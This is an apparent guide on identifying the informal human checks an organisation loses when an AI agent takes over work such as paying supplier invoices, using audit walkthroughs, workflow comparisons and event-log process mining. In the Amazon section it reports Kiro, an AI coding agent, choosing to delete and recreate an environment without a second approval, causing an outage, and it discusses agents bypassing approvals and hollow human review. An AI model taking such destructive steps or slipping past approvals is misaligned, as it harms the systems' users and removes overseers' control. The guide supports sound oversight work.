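# How to find the human checks that an AI agent deployment removed

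## What a human check is and how automation removes it

Organisations that handle invoices, claims, applications or orders rely on people to catch the cases that should not go through. Written rules require some of this checking, but much of the rest is habit. An employee notices something odd and holds the case while asking about it. Many organisations now give this work to an AI agent, a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. They can transfer the required checks to the agent because those checks are written down. The habitual checks are lost when the employees who made them leave, often before anyone knows that something needs replacing.

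In an invented example, a clerk at a company spent years opening each supplier invoice, matching it with the order and the delivery note, and releasing the payment. An AI agent now does all three. A longtime supplier emails to say that it has changed banks. Its invoice number follows on from the last one, and the amounts match the order. But the supplier's bookkeeper, who normally writes one line and signs with an initial, has sent two formal paragraphs beginning "Dear Valued Partner". The clerk would have phoned the supplier before paying, but the agent updates the account and pays.

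A capable model could probably have spotted the change of style if someone had given it the old emails and told it to compare them. Nobody did, because nobody else at the company knew that the clerk was making this comparison.

### Decision points, checks and controls

A decision point is a place in a workflow where a person could stop, change, delay or question a case. A clerk who releases a whole morning's invoices without objecting has still passed through a decision point with each one, because they could have objected. A check is what the person at a decision point looked for and what they did when they found it.

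*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides a working control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. A human check has the same three parts: the clerk notices the email's unfamiliar style, judges that it matters and holds the payment. Automation can remove one part and leave the others. If the agent writes "tone differs from earlier emails" in a log that nobody reads, it still detects the difference, but the check is gone because nobody acts on it.

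A formal control is a check that a written rule requires, such as a second signature. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how developers build and test agents, gives approvals, compliance checks and segregation of duties as examples. (Under segregation of duties, one person might enter a supplier's bank details and another approve the payment.) The survey also says that companies must enforce these controls even when an agent could get round them by using a different tool.

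An implicit check is one that people made in practice although no rule or system recorded it. When a second person signs an approval, the signature is a formal control, and whatever the signer looks at before signing is an implicit check. A company that replaces the signature with an automated approval can truthfully tell its auditors that it still has an approval step, but the step may have lost most of its usefulness.

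### Kinds of implicit check

The most familiar kind of human check is noticing something while doing another task. For example, a clerk opens an invoice to copy the total and sees that the delivery address is a private house. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators notice abnormal behaviour in the readings they use to run the plant, but may be poor at noticing it in other readings. Giving people a log to fill in does not fix this, because they can write numbers down without noticing what they are. So a company that automates a task cannot count on a person assigned to monitor it to notice the same problems.

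A delay can also act as a check, although this stretches the definition. Suppose the clerk paid all invoices on Fridays for convenience. If a supplier sent the same invoice twice on Monday and wrote to apologise on Wednesday, no money would have moved yet. The clerk wasn't looking for errors, but the wait gave other people time to find them. An agent that pays within minutes removes that wait, even if every employee stays.

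Asking a colleague is another human check. For example, a clerk asks the buyer at the next desk, "Did we really order forty chairs?" The question takes ten seconds and leaves no record.

Clerks also check whether a rule fits the case, and they make an exception when it doesn't. For example, a clerk might let through an invoice without the required order number because a site manager had to order pumps by telephone during a flood.

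A clerk can refuse when a director tells them to pay for consultancy that nobody has seen. The clerk is also answerable by name. Their initials go on every payment run and an auditor may ask about one of them two years later, so the clerk looks again at anything that would be awkward to explain. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that the mechanisms by which a public bureaucracy serves its purposes presuppose officials who are moral agents, people whom others expect to hold responsibility for what they do. A company's payments desk depends on the same expectation. An AI agent can decline a payment if its training or instructions lead it to, but it does not risk losing its job over the answer it gives an auditor.

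### Knowing more than one can say

Several of these checks rest on tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not put into words and may be unable to. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." One of his examples was a familiar face. We recognise it at a glance, yet any description we could give would fit millions of other people. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, Fuchs hesitated, and recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking about.

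Polanyi's explanation is that we attend to the whole while relying on particulars we aren't attending to. The clerk attends to the thought "this isn't from her" while relying on the greeting, the length and perhaps the hour of sending. People can also be wrong about what they rely on. Polanyi cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones led to it. A clerk could likewise be good at catching false emails and sincerely give a wrong account of how they do it.

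The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge, he writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, is tacit "for no deep reason", because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what you need to know. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, like riding a bicycle, which science could in principle spell out. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and Collins sees no way to spell it out with what we now know. In one of his examples, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge.

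For the invented company, the main distinction is between knowledge that nobody has happened to mention and knowledge that is hard to put into words. One question would reveal that the supplier's bookkeeper takes every August off. A sense of how much informality is normal between two firms that have traded for years is much closer to the collective kind. The person who has the knowledge can't easily sort it, because according to Collins all three kinds feel the same from the inside and mostly occur together. A clerk who says "I just know" may be unable to explain the knowledge, or may be able to explain it plainly if asked the right question.

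In offices, much of this knowledge probably goes unsaid for ordinary reasons. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing such knowledge through AI, cites earlier research finding that people are too busy to articulate what they know, that technical and remote workplaces offer few informal exchanges, and that some employees deliberately hide knowledge from colleagues. Agents do pick up many unstated expectations, and those tested for *CoworkerBench* (2026) passed 69.7% of its organisational checks, but they also miss others. In one case from *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), an agent found a half-finished poster in a team folder and shared it with the team, although the person making it had not wanted anyone to see it yet.

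### Work as written and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish Work-As-Imagined from Work-As-Done. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, defines the first as what should happen under nominal conditions and the second as what actually happens. Better-written procedures would narrow the gap between the two but not close it, because complex workplaces change before anyone can finish describing them. The work succeeds because people keep adjusting it to the conditions they meet.

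For *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), Suchman recorded and transcribed conversations in the accounting office of a large corporation. The official procedure for paying a supplier had seven steps: the purchase order goes out in three copies; accounting files its copy; the receiving department marks off the goods as they arrive; the supplier's invoice comes in, and a clerk matches it with the other two documents; the clerk audits price, quantity, tax and so on; if there are no discrepancies, payment begins; and the papers go into the paid file together. The procedure has no step for handling discrepancies.

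Suchman followed one overdue invoice, for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The original purchase order was missing. The files showed that all eight items had arrived, but the only payments on record were for items 3 and 8. Items 1, 2, 4 and 5 therefore looked unpaid, but the supplier had told the clerk that this invoice was the last. The clerk and her supervisor went through the files together until the clerk saw that the invoice for item 8 was only a page 2. The tax on it was too high for item 8 alone, so page 1 must have listed the other four items, and the company had already paid for them. The supervisor told her to ring the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for the missing page.

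That episode included a held payment, a consultation, arithmetic nobody had asked for and a telephone call, very little of which would show afterwards. Suchman explains that in such a case the office pays as though the record were complete and then fills in the missing documents. She insists that this isn't fakery, because putting the record in order is how the staff account for their work under the procedure. But someone who opened the file a year later would find an invoice, a receipt and a cheque, all apparently in sequence. The episode shows that a tidy payment file is poor evidence that the payment was uneventful. Suchman presents only this one episode and calls the study suggestive, so we can't infer from it how often clerks do this.

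Written procedures therefore understate what a company loses when an agent replaces the clerk, and people who build agents tend to start from something like those procedures. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, model any action in a company as a trigger, a decision and an execution, with control as an optional stage after either of the last two. This model has an obvious place for a second signature, but not for what the clerk notices while deciding, unless someone looks inside the decision stage. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) describes the result: engineers typically lack direct access to the business's informal rules and exception handling, and build agents that behave correctly in ideal scenarios but break down in real ones.

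Work as done was not necessarily better. EUROCONTROL treats everyday adjustment as the source of failures as well as successes, and the clerk who waved through the flood pumps might also have waved through a friend's invoice. Finding that a check existed does not settle whether it deserves a replacement.

### When nobody is left to do the rest

Bainbridge's paper helps explain why earlier automation did not expose this problem as sharply. She wrote that the designer of a control system may see human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. The designer automates what can be specified and leaves the operators "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and operators often get little support in doing them. Operators also have to fill the gaps in operating procedures, which cannot cover every possibility. Bainbridge found it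 ironic that companies train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

Bainbridge assumed throughout that "there will always be a substantial human involvement with automated systems," partly because automating everything would not always pay. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies her observations to AI agents and points out that they concern automation in which a person still checks the results and can step in.

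When that person is removed, no one does the leftover tasks, and the tasks become harder to see. A designer who had to state every rule would find the tasks that no rule covered and have to leave them to an operator. Agents need far less specification. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts this among their core benefits, but warns that it also raises the risk of unforeseen and consequential actions. The invented company's agent does not stop at the strange email just because it has no rule for strange emails. It carries on, and the payment looks like any other.

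*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how managers can see plausible output and infer that AI has replaced the capability behind it, when the organisation was also relying on informal review and tacit coordination that dashboards do not easily capture. Managers can make this mistake in good faith. The paper's argument is conceptual and it presents no new data, but the argument fits the invoice case well.

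Keeping a reviewer may not help much. Suppose the clerk stays on to approve the agent's payments from a screen that shows only a supplier name, an amount and a green tick. The decision point is still on the organisation chart, but the clerk no longer sees the wording of the email, so the check has gone. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to exercise independent judgement. Mitchell and colleagues add, from a review of other people's studies, that prolonged use of AI systems weakens the skills a reviewer needs. A search for removed checks should therefore include steps that still have a human reviewer.

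### The two questions

A company in this position has to find out which decision points went, and what each one was checking.

The first question is who had the chance to stop a payment before the company deployed the agent, and who has it now. The company can work this out from records such as job descriptions, system permissions and signatures, although it may miss some people, for instance the buyer at the next desk.

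The second is harder because a single decision point can hold many checks, and the clerk may have needed some of them only once in three years. People who made a check may be unable to describe it, or may describe it wrongly. The company's incident reports won't help much with the checks that worked, either. EUROCONTROL complains that safety management studies the one event in 10,000 that goes wrong and ignores the 9,999 that go right. A false invoice that the clerk queried and threw away belongs with the 9,999. The company lost no money on it, so nobody had a reason to write it down.

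## Comparing the workflow before and after the agent

The invented company pays 12,000 supplier invoices a year. Before it had the agent, a clerk matched every invoice with the order and the delivery note, and a team leader approved the 1,200 invoices above €10,000. The agent now does both jobs, and a person sees only the invoices it flags. To find out who lost the chance to stop a payment, the company can draw the workflow as it was on a date before the agent and as it is now, then mark every step where a person used to handle an invoice and no longer does.

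There is little published guidance on making this comparison for AI agents. The closest is a course design in *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* (Jalali, 2026), in which students draw a process as it stands before they add any AI. For each AI component they propose, they note which part of the process it would replace or support, which people and systems work there now, and what inputs, outputs and transfers of control occur there. They then measure how the process currently performs. Jalali tried this with 25 groups of students working on a fictitious bank, which is weak evidence about whether a real company would find its lost checks this way.

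The invented company would also have to change parts of the method. The students draw a normative model, meaning the process as it is supposed to run. For Suchman's accounting office, that model would have shown the seven official steps but no telephone call. The performance measures include throughput and waiting time, by which a clerk who holds all payments until Friday is just a bottleneck.

### Drawing the two versions

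The first drawing should show the workflow on a date before anything started to change, which may be months before the launch. During a trial, a clerk who sees that the agent has already matched an invoice may stop reading it closely, so a drawing from that period would miss what the clerk used to do. If the invented company launched its agent in March after a trial that began in January, it should pick a date in the previous autumn. It should also look back over the twelve months before that date, because some people handle invoices only at year-end or while the clerk is on holiday.

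Auditors have a good technique for making the drawing, called a walkthrough. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, describes it in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin until it appears in the company's financial records, using the same documents and systems as the staff. At each important point, the auditor asks the staff what the procedures require of them. The questions should go beyond that one transaction, so that the auditor also learns about the other kinds of transaction the process handles.

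At the invented company, someone could start with an ordinary invoice, then follow one above €10,000, one without an order number, one from a new supplier and one with new bank details. On the first drawing, they mark every place where a person opened an invoice, typed something from it, passed it on, signed it or kept it waiting. Marking only approvals would miss the clerk who notices a private address while copying out a total. They should also include people outside the accounts department, such as the buyer who answers questions about chairs.

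At each mark, they then ask whether a person still handles the invoice and still sees what they used to see. Asking what people see helps them notice cases like the buyer, who still sits at the next desk and would still answer a question, but the agent has no reason to ask one.

The clerk had 12,000 chances a year to stop an invoice and the team leader had 1,200, for a total of 13,200. Suppose the agent flags three invoices in every hundred. A person then sees 360 a year, and nobody looks at the other 11,640. Reviewing those 360 is a different check from the clerk's, because the clerk saw every invoice, including those with nothing obviously wrong, and the new reviewer sees only the ones the agent has flagged. The invoice with the changed bank account matched its order, and the agent paid it without flagging it. The queue of flagged invoices therefore belongs on the second drawing as a new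 decision point, and the clerk's old one still counts as removed.

The company has also lost the separation of duties on large invoices, because one agent now does the matching and approval that two people used to split. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists separation of duties among the practices that organisations can extend from people to agents. But giving the approval to a second agent may restore less separation than the drawing suggests, because both agents could make the same mistake. The report cites a test of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The second drawing should therefore name the model behind each agent, as the first names the people.

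### Which documents to use

Much of this information is already in the company's files, though each kind of document covers only part of it.

| Document | What you can learn from it | What you can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission settings | Who was able to open, change, hold or release a payment | Whether they ever did, and what they could have done but by custom didn't |
| Approval limits | Whose approval each size of payment needed | What the approver looked at |
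| Separation-of-duties rules | Which tasks had to go to different people | Whether the second person looked for themselves or trusted the first |
| Control register (the company's list of its formal controls) | Which checks the company knew it had, and who was responsible for them | Any implicit check |
| Rotas | Who was at the desk, and who covered for them | What they did there, and whom they asked |
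| Training notes | What experienced staff thought a newcomer should watch for | What people learned later, and which advice they had stopped following |

Permission settings and approval limits are the quickest way to a first list, and the control register will confirm most of it. These sources show little beyond the company's formal controls. Rotas can identify people whom nobody thought of as part of the process. For example, a part-timer who covered the desk every August might be the only person who knew that the bookkeeper took holidays that month. Training notes are the most likely of the six to include an implicit check, usually in a single line such as "ring them if it comes twice". Event logs, the tables in which systems record each step of a case, can add steps that appear in none of these documents.

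The documents are most useful where they conflict. Suppose the rules prohibit whoever enters a supplier's bank details from approving the payment, but the permission settings let the clerk do both. For years the clerk asked a colleague to approve anyway, so the duties really were separated, but only because of the clerk's habit. An agent given the clerk's permissions won't have that habit, so it can enter the details and approve the payment itself.

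### The outages at Amazon

Something like this may have happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported, in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, that one AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. A second person would normally have had to approve the changes, but the engineers had not required this.

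Amazon blames the outage on misconfigured access controls, which it calls user error, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper also reported a second incident. Amazon denies that it affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

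The argument over whether to blame the AI matters less than it seems to when comparing two versions of a workflow. A misconfigured role is one way an agent can come to act without a second approval, so the two accounts could both be right. After the outage, Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access (access to the live systems that customers use), which suggests that the earlier approval was either a custom or a rule that some engineers' permissions let them skip. A workflow diagram based on what engineers normally did would therefore have shown two people, but only one if it were based on this engineer's permissions. Amazon has a fair point that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment manually, though we can't tell whether that engineer would have asked a colleague first.

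In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) describes four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Roytburg relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon maintains that none of the incidents it reviewed involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon has not said which incident this was, so we don't know whether it was the six-hour outage.

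In the wiki case a person still made the decision, but perhaps nobody involved knew that the page was old. People who use a company's internal pages for long enough learn which ones to distrust, and they rarely write that down. At the invented company, the clerk might know that half the contacts in the supplier directory have moved on. An agent that looks up a telephone number there has no such warning. So the drawings should include the sources of information at each step, with the name of anyone who knew how far to trust them.

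Accounts also conflict on what Amazon did next. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, cites a Financial Times report on an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure. According to the report, senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement, and in its own statement it calls reports of new approval rules for engineers using AI tools false. Roytburg, citing CNBC, adds that Treadwell had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, which could mean sign-offs or other measures.

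An outsider can't tell whether that sign-off exists, and people inside a company can be just as unsure about their own approvals. For example, a manager may announce an approval requirement by email, but nobody changes the system to enforce it and only some of the staff comply. When the invented company lists an approval, it should therefore note why people obtained it. A block in the payment system will stop an agent, but the agent won't know about a requirement that appears only in an old email unless someone gives it the email.

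### Before deployment or afterwards

A company that makes the comparison before deployment can gather much better evidence. The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing whether a control works by how much evidence they produce, from least to most: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Before deployment, the invented company can use all four. Someone can sit beside the clerk for a week and then match a batch of invoices themselves to see what they miss.

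Once the clerk has left, the company can no longer observe the check. It can repeat the check only if the clerk agrees to come back and go through old invoices, or if someone else can imitate how the clerk did it. Otherwise, the company has to ask people about the check and inspect records. The PCAOB does not accept asking alone as sufficient evidence that a control is effective, and Suchman's example of the overdue invoice showed how little of a clerk's work a payment file records. Old permission settings may be gone too, because many systems keep only the current ones. A company that is starting late should first ask its IT department for a backup from the chosen date, then contact the people who left while they still remember the work and are willing to talk about it.

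The drawback of starting early is that the second drawing shows only the planned workflow. A plan for Kiro would presumably have shown it asking for authorisation by default, and would have been wrong about the engineer whose permissions were broader than expected. So the company should make the first drawing early and redraw the second a few weeks after launch, using the live settings and some real cases.

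The external auditors may have no reason to look for anything important that the company overlooked. When a company replaces a control during the year, *AS 2201* lets the auditor give an opinion on the company's controls without testing the old one, provided the new one meets the same objectives and has run for long enough to test. The auditor may still need to test the old control for the separate audit of the financial statements. An agent that reliably enforces the €10,000 limit could satisfy that standard without anyone asking what else the team leader looked at.

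### Filling in an inventory entry

The inventory entry for each removed decision point records who acted, what information they used, what they checked, what happened next, and what performs that step now. Auditors and finance departments already keep similar records for management reviews, in which a knowledgeable person checks figures or estimates for mistakes. Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020), in *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, interviewed accounting staff and auditors at eight public companies about these reviews. They recommend documenting a review's inputs, steps and criteria, and what falls outside its scope. They also urge companies to record how experienced reviewers reach their decisions, because companies may lose that expertise when the reviewers change jobs.

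The field for what was checked is the hard one to fill in. If you ask the team leader what they did with invoices above €10,000, they will probably say they "looked them over". That is true but too vague to help anyone replace the check. Auditors have to get past the same answer, and some of the questions in *AS 2201* work well for drawing out what the person actually checked.

Auditors ask "what could go wrong?" about an account in the financial statements. The same question works for a single approval, where it becomes "what kind of bad invoice would this person have stopped?" The team leader might answer that they were looking for bills from unfamiliar suppliers and bills much larger than usual.

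The company next needs to establish how large an error has to be before the reviewer notices it, which auditors call the precision of a control. A team leader who remembers that a cleaning firm normally charges about €14,000 will query a bill for €40,000 but pass one for €14,600. Without knowing this threshold, the company can't judge whether the agent is a fair replacement. If the order has the right price, the agent might catch the €600 error that the team leader always missed. But it might pay the €40,000 bill if someone had entered the same wrong figure on the order.

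*AS 2201* also tells auditors to consider whether the person had the authority and competence to perform the control, and how much it depended on other controls. The team leader may have had authority to refuse any supplier except one owned by the director's brother. They may also have skipped the delivery note because the clerk had already checked it. In that case, their approval was only as reliable as the clerk's matching, and the two entries should refer to each other.

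The audit standard has a different purpose, though, so the company shouldn't copy its thresholds. Auditors look for weaknesses that could lead to a material misstatement, roughly one large enough to change an investor's decision, and they need not search for anything less severe. A false invoice for €8,000 would hardly matter by that measure. Auditors also need not test redundant controls in most cases, but this inventory needs both controls in a redundant pair, since one deployment can remove them together. The PCAOB judges a weakness by whether an error could reasonably get through, regardless of whether one already has. That principle does apply here, so a check belongs in the inventory even if nobody can remember it catching anything.

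An entry can also be too long. The finance staff whom Fogarty and colleagues interviewed complained that documenting judgements in more detail mainly raised more questions, which then needed documenting too. They had an interest in complaining, since their companies bear the cost, and a foundation linked to financial executives helped to support the study. Still, an inventory that takes a month per entry will never be finished. It is sensible to stop once a stranger could use the entry to make a decent guess at whether the team leader would have held an old invoice.

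Here is an entry for the team leader's approval at the invented company:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Decision point | Approval of invoices above €10,000, about 1,200 a year |
| Who acted | The team leader, or a deputy during holidays |
| Information | Invoice, order and delivery note; the clerk's notes; memory of the supplier's earlier bills |
| What they checked | Whether the company knew the supplier, and whether the bill was in line with earlier ones |
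| Smallest error they would notice | A bill about a third above the supplier's usual one, by the team leader's own estimate |
| What they would miss | Small overcharges, and a large bill that the supplier had split into two below €10,000 |
| What followed | The team leader held the invoice and telephoned the buyer |
| Why people obtained the approval | The payment system would not release the money without it |
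| What does it now | The agent confirms that the three documents agree; nobody compares the bill with earlier ones |
| Evidence | A backup of the system's approval limits, and one conversation with the team leader |

The "third" is someone's guess about their own habits, and the deputy may have used a different figure or none. The split bill also needs following up. The team leader would never have seen two €9,000 invoices from the same firm for the same job, but the clerk would have seen both, perhaps on the same morning. The clerk's entry therefore has to record whether the clerk would have said anything.

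## Finding decision points in event logs

The clerk and the team leader worked mostly in the company's payment system, which recorded many of their steps. The company can use that record to see how people handled all 12,000 invoices in a year. It covers kinds of invoice that nobody followed in a walkthrough and includes steps that nobody thought to mention.

### What an event log contains

*Event Log Generation* (2022), a survey of people who produce event logs in industry, gives the minimum contents of each row as a case identifier, which ties together all the steps for one invoice, and the name of the activity. Most logs also give the time. Some name the person or system that acted and include other data, such as the amount. Here is how one invoice might look in the invented company's log:

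| Case | Time | Activity | Who acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4417 | Monday 09:12 | Invoice received | Payment system |
| 4417 | Monday 10:40 | Matched with order | Clerk |
| 4417 | Monday 10:44 | Payment held | Clerk |
| 4417 | Thursday 15:20 | Hold removed | Clerk |
| 4417 | Friday 11:00 | Payment released | Clerk |

We can tell that the clerk had a doubt on Monday and had settled it by Thursday, but not what the doubt was or how the clerk settled it.

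Few companies have a table like this ready to use. *Event Log Generation* reports that producing one takes substantial effort, because someone has to extract the data and arrange it this way. The data can come from several places, as in the example log in *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (2021), which combines a hospital's information system with its email. If the invented company added its email and telephone records, it might find calls that the clerk never entered in the payment system. This would mean searching its employees' correspondence, so it should first agree with them on what it will look at.

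### From the log to a process model

Process mining uses event logs to reconstruct how people actually did the work. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) lists four basic uses. Discovery builds a model of the process from the log. Conformance checking compares the log with a model of how the process should run. Performance mining measures things like time and cost, and variant analysis compares how the process runs for different groups of cases.

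The simplest kind of discovery only requires counting. The software sorts the rows by invoice and time, counts how often one activity directly follows another, and draws an arrow for each such pair. *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining* (2026) used this method on hospital records. The resulting diagram had a main route from the emergency room to a hospital stay to discharge, with optional detours through intensive care.

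In the diagram of the invented log, four arrows lead out of "Matched with order". The clerk sent 11,040 invoices straight on for payment, held 480 and later paid them, returned 300 to the supplier, and paid 180 after logging a call to the supplier. Each invoice counts once, and the team leader's approvals come later in the diagram. The log therefore shows the clerk stepping in on 960 invoices, or 8% of the total.

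Process mining software usually lets the user hide rare paths to make the diagram readable. Hiding them here would be a mistake because a 2% cut-off would remove the telephone calls, which make up 1.5% of the cases.

Analysts judge a discovered model by its fitness, meaning how much of the recorded behaviour it can reproduce, and its precision, which falls when the model also allows behaviour that never occurred. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) reports a fitness of 1.0 and a precision of 0.71 for a model of 1,820 patient stays, and concludes that the department had no defined standard process. That conclusion may be too strong, since precision also depends on the algorithm that builds the model. Fitness matters more than precision for an inventory of lost checks, because a model that leaves out one odd invoice may leave out the only trace of a check.

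### Traces that suggest a judgement

A branch in the diagram need not be a human decision. The payment system might send every invoice above €10,000 to the team leader automatically. Six kinds of trace are more likely to come from someone's judgement, though each can have a duller cause:

| Trace in the log | Check it may point to | Duller explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | The clerk doubted something and asked about it | The month's budget had run out |
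| Return | The clerk found a wrong price or a missing detail | The supplier asked for the invoice back |
| Rework (the same step twice) | Someone looked again and found a mistake | The screen froze and the clerk clicked twice |
| Override of a system warning | The clerk judged that the rule didn't fit the case | The warning is usually wrong and everyone ignores it |
| Reassignment | A colleague knew the supplier better | Holiday cover |
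| Unexplained wait | The clerk was waiting for an answer from the next desk | The clerk pays everything on Fridays |

Waits are the hardest of these to interpret because a different case may have caused them. *Discovery of Decision Synchronization Patterns from Event Logs* (Kuijpers, Winter and Dijkman, 2026) describes a method that replays a log against a process model to find moments when a step could have started but did not. In one example, a worker is free and a job worth 100 is ready, but the worker waits because a job worth 855 is coming. The method also covers waiting because the next queue is full, waiting to fill a batch, and saving a shared resource for something else. It reliably recovered these patterns, but only from artificial logs into which the researchers had built them.

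The clerk's Friday payments would probably show up as a batch. The company can then separate the waits for Friday from the waits it needs to ask about, but it should keep the Friday waits in the inventory because they gave suppliers time to report their own mistakes.

*A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations* (Grohs, Cordes and Rehse, 2025) also gives a procedure for sorting odd traces, based on 32 earlier papers, six interviews with practitioners and a focus group of three researchers. The analyst first asks whether a trace's deviation from the process model is just an error in the log, then whether the model is wrong, and then whether the case was a justified exception that the model left out for practical reasons. The analyst assesses whether the deviation helps or harms the process only if none of these explains it.

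The invented company can use the first two questions as they are. But the procedure filters out justified exceptions as irrelevant to the business, even though they are some of the most useful cases for this inventory. When the clerk paid for the flood pumps without an order number, someone had to decide that the exception was justified, and the agent may not be able to make that decision.

### Searching for odd traces automatically

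Reading 12,000 traces by eye is impractical. Researchers at Utrecht University have automated much of the search for workarounds in hospitals. A workaround is a deliberate departure from procedure that serves the same goal. It isn't the same as a check, and some workarounds skip one. But both can make a case look different from similar cases, so the method should work fairly well for finding checks too.

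*The SWORD is Mightier Than the Interview* (van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues, 2022) introduced Semi-automated WORkaround Detection (SWORD), a set of 22 patterns to look for in a log, such as an activity repeated immediately or an unusually long gap between two steps. Sixteen patterns come from earlier research and six from an analysis of 81 known workarounds.

Van der Waal and colleagues tried three of the patterns on data from the University Medical Center Utrecht. Staff there are supposed to register a patient's measurements before doing anything else. The log contained runs of registrations too close together for staff to have followed this rule, including one employee who entered the vital signs of five patients in under three minutes. The employee had presumably measured all five earlier and written the results on paper.

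Both a nurse and a physician are supposed to see each emergency patient, so the researchers also looked for visits in which one person had logged both steps. One person had done so in all 5,460 visits in a year's data that recorded both steps. The researchers could not tell whether staff departed from the procedure or they had misunderstood it themselves. This matters for the invented company because its "who acted" column names whoever pressed the button. If the clerk entered the team leader's approvals, the log would show the clerk doing both people's work.

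In a further study, van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues applied the method to two departments of the same hospital and identified 11 types of workaround. Their data covered one week, with 341 emergency visits and 31 stays on a nursing ward, and was suitable for nine patterns. For most patterns, the software ranked cases by how many standard deviations they were from the average. The researchers then showed the most unusual cases to one physician from each department.

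For instance, some emergency visits appeared to last more than three days, although patients always leave within 24 hours. The physician recognised that on busy days, nurses sent patients home and left their records under "Administrative" until they had time to fill them in. Staff could not record a discharge until they had entered certain checks, even irrelevant ones such as a pain score for someone with trouble breathing.

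Each physician spent an hour and a half on this, whereas earlier studies based on interviews and observation had needed 20 to 30 hours of experts' time. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of using logs. It leaves out the researchers' own time, most of which went into extracting and preparing the data. The researchers also didn't run separate interviews in the same two departments, so we don't know how many workarounds the logs missed. The physicians found it harder to judge cases that involved only other staff, and the researchers expected that interviewing nurses would have turned up more workarounds.

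The ranking also favoured unusually high values over unusually low ones. At the invented company, it would be better at finding an invoice that waited three weeks than one the clerk paid in ten seconds because a director was standing there.

In *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds* (2021), Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues started instead with 51 workarounds they had found through interviews and observation in five healthcare organisations, then looked for eight of them in the logs of a sixth. One was screening patients for malnutrition before their formal admission instead of after it. This was easy to spot from the timestamps in the log. One patient arrived at 15:39, was screened at 15:48 and was admitted at 18:24.

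The hospital's team picked workarounds that seemed feasible to trace in data, so we can't use the study to estimate what share of such habits leaves a trace. But it does suggest that once the clerk has described a habit in an interview, the company can use the log to count how often it occurred.

A company without a data analyst could also try the tool that van der Waal, van de Weerd and Reijers describe in *SWORD Extractor*. It helps users with little technical experience get from an event log to a list of suspicious cases.

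### Inferring the rule behind a branch

Once the company has found a branch, it can use decision mining to infer what determined which path an invoice took. Researchers usually treat this as a classification problem, as Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2021) explain in *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results*.

1. Choose the branch. After matching an invoice, the clerk either held it or did not.
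2. Make a table with one row per invoice, containing what the clerk could have known at that moment: the amount, the supplier, whether there was an order number, whether the bank details were new, and so on. Leave out anything entered later. A "reason for hold" field would predict every hold perfectly, because the clerk filled it in only for invoices they had already held.
3. Fit a decision tree. The software tries each column and cut-off, picks the question that best separates the held invoices from the others, and repeats this within each group.
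4. Read the branches of the tree as rules. Analysts use trees instead of neural networks here because people can read them.
5. List the holds that the rules do not cover.

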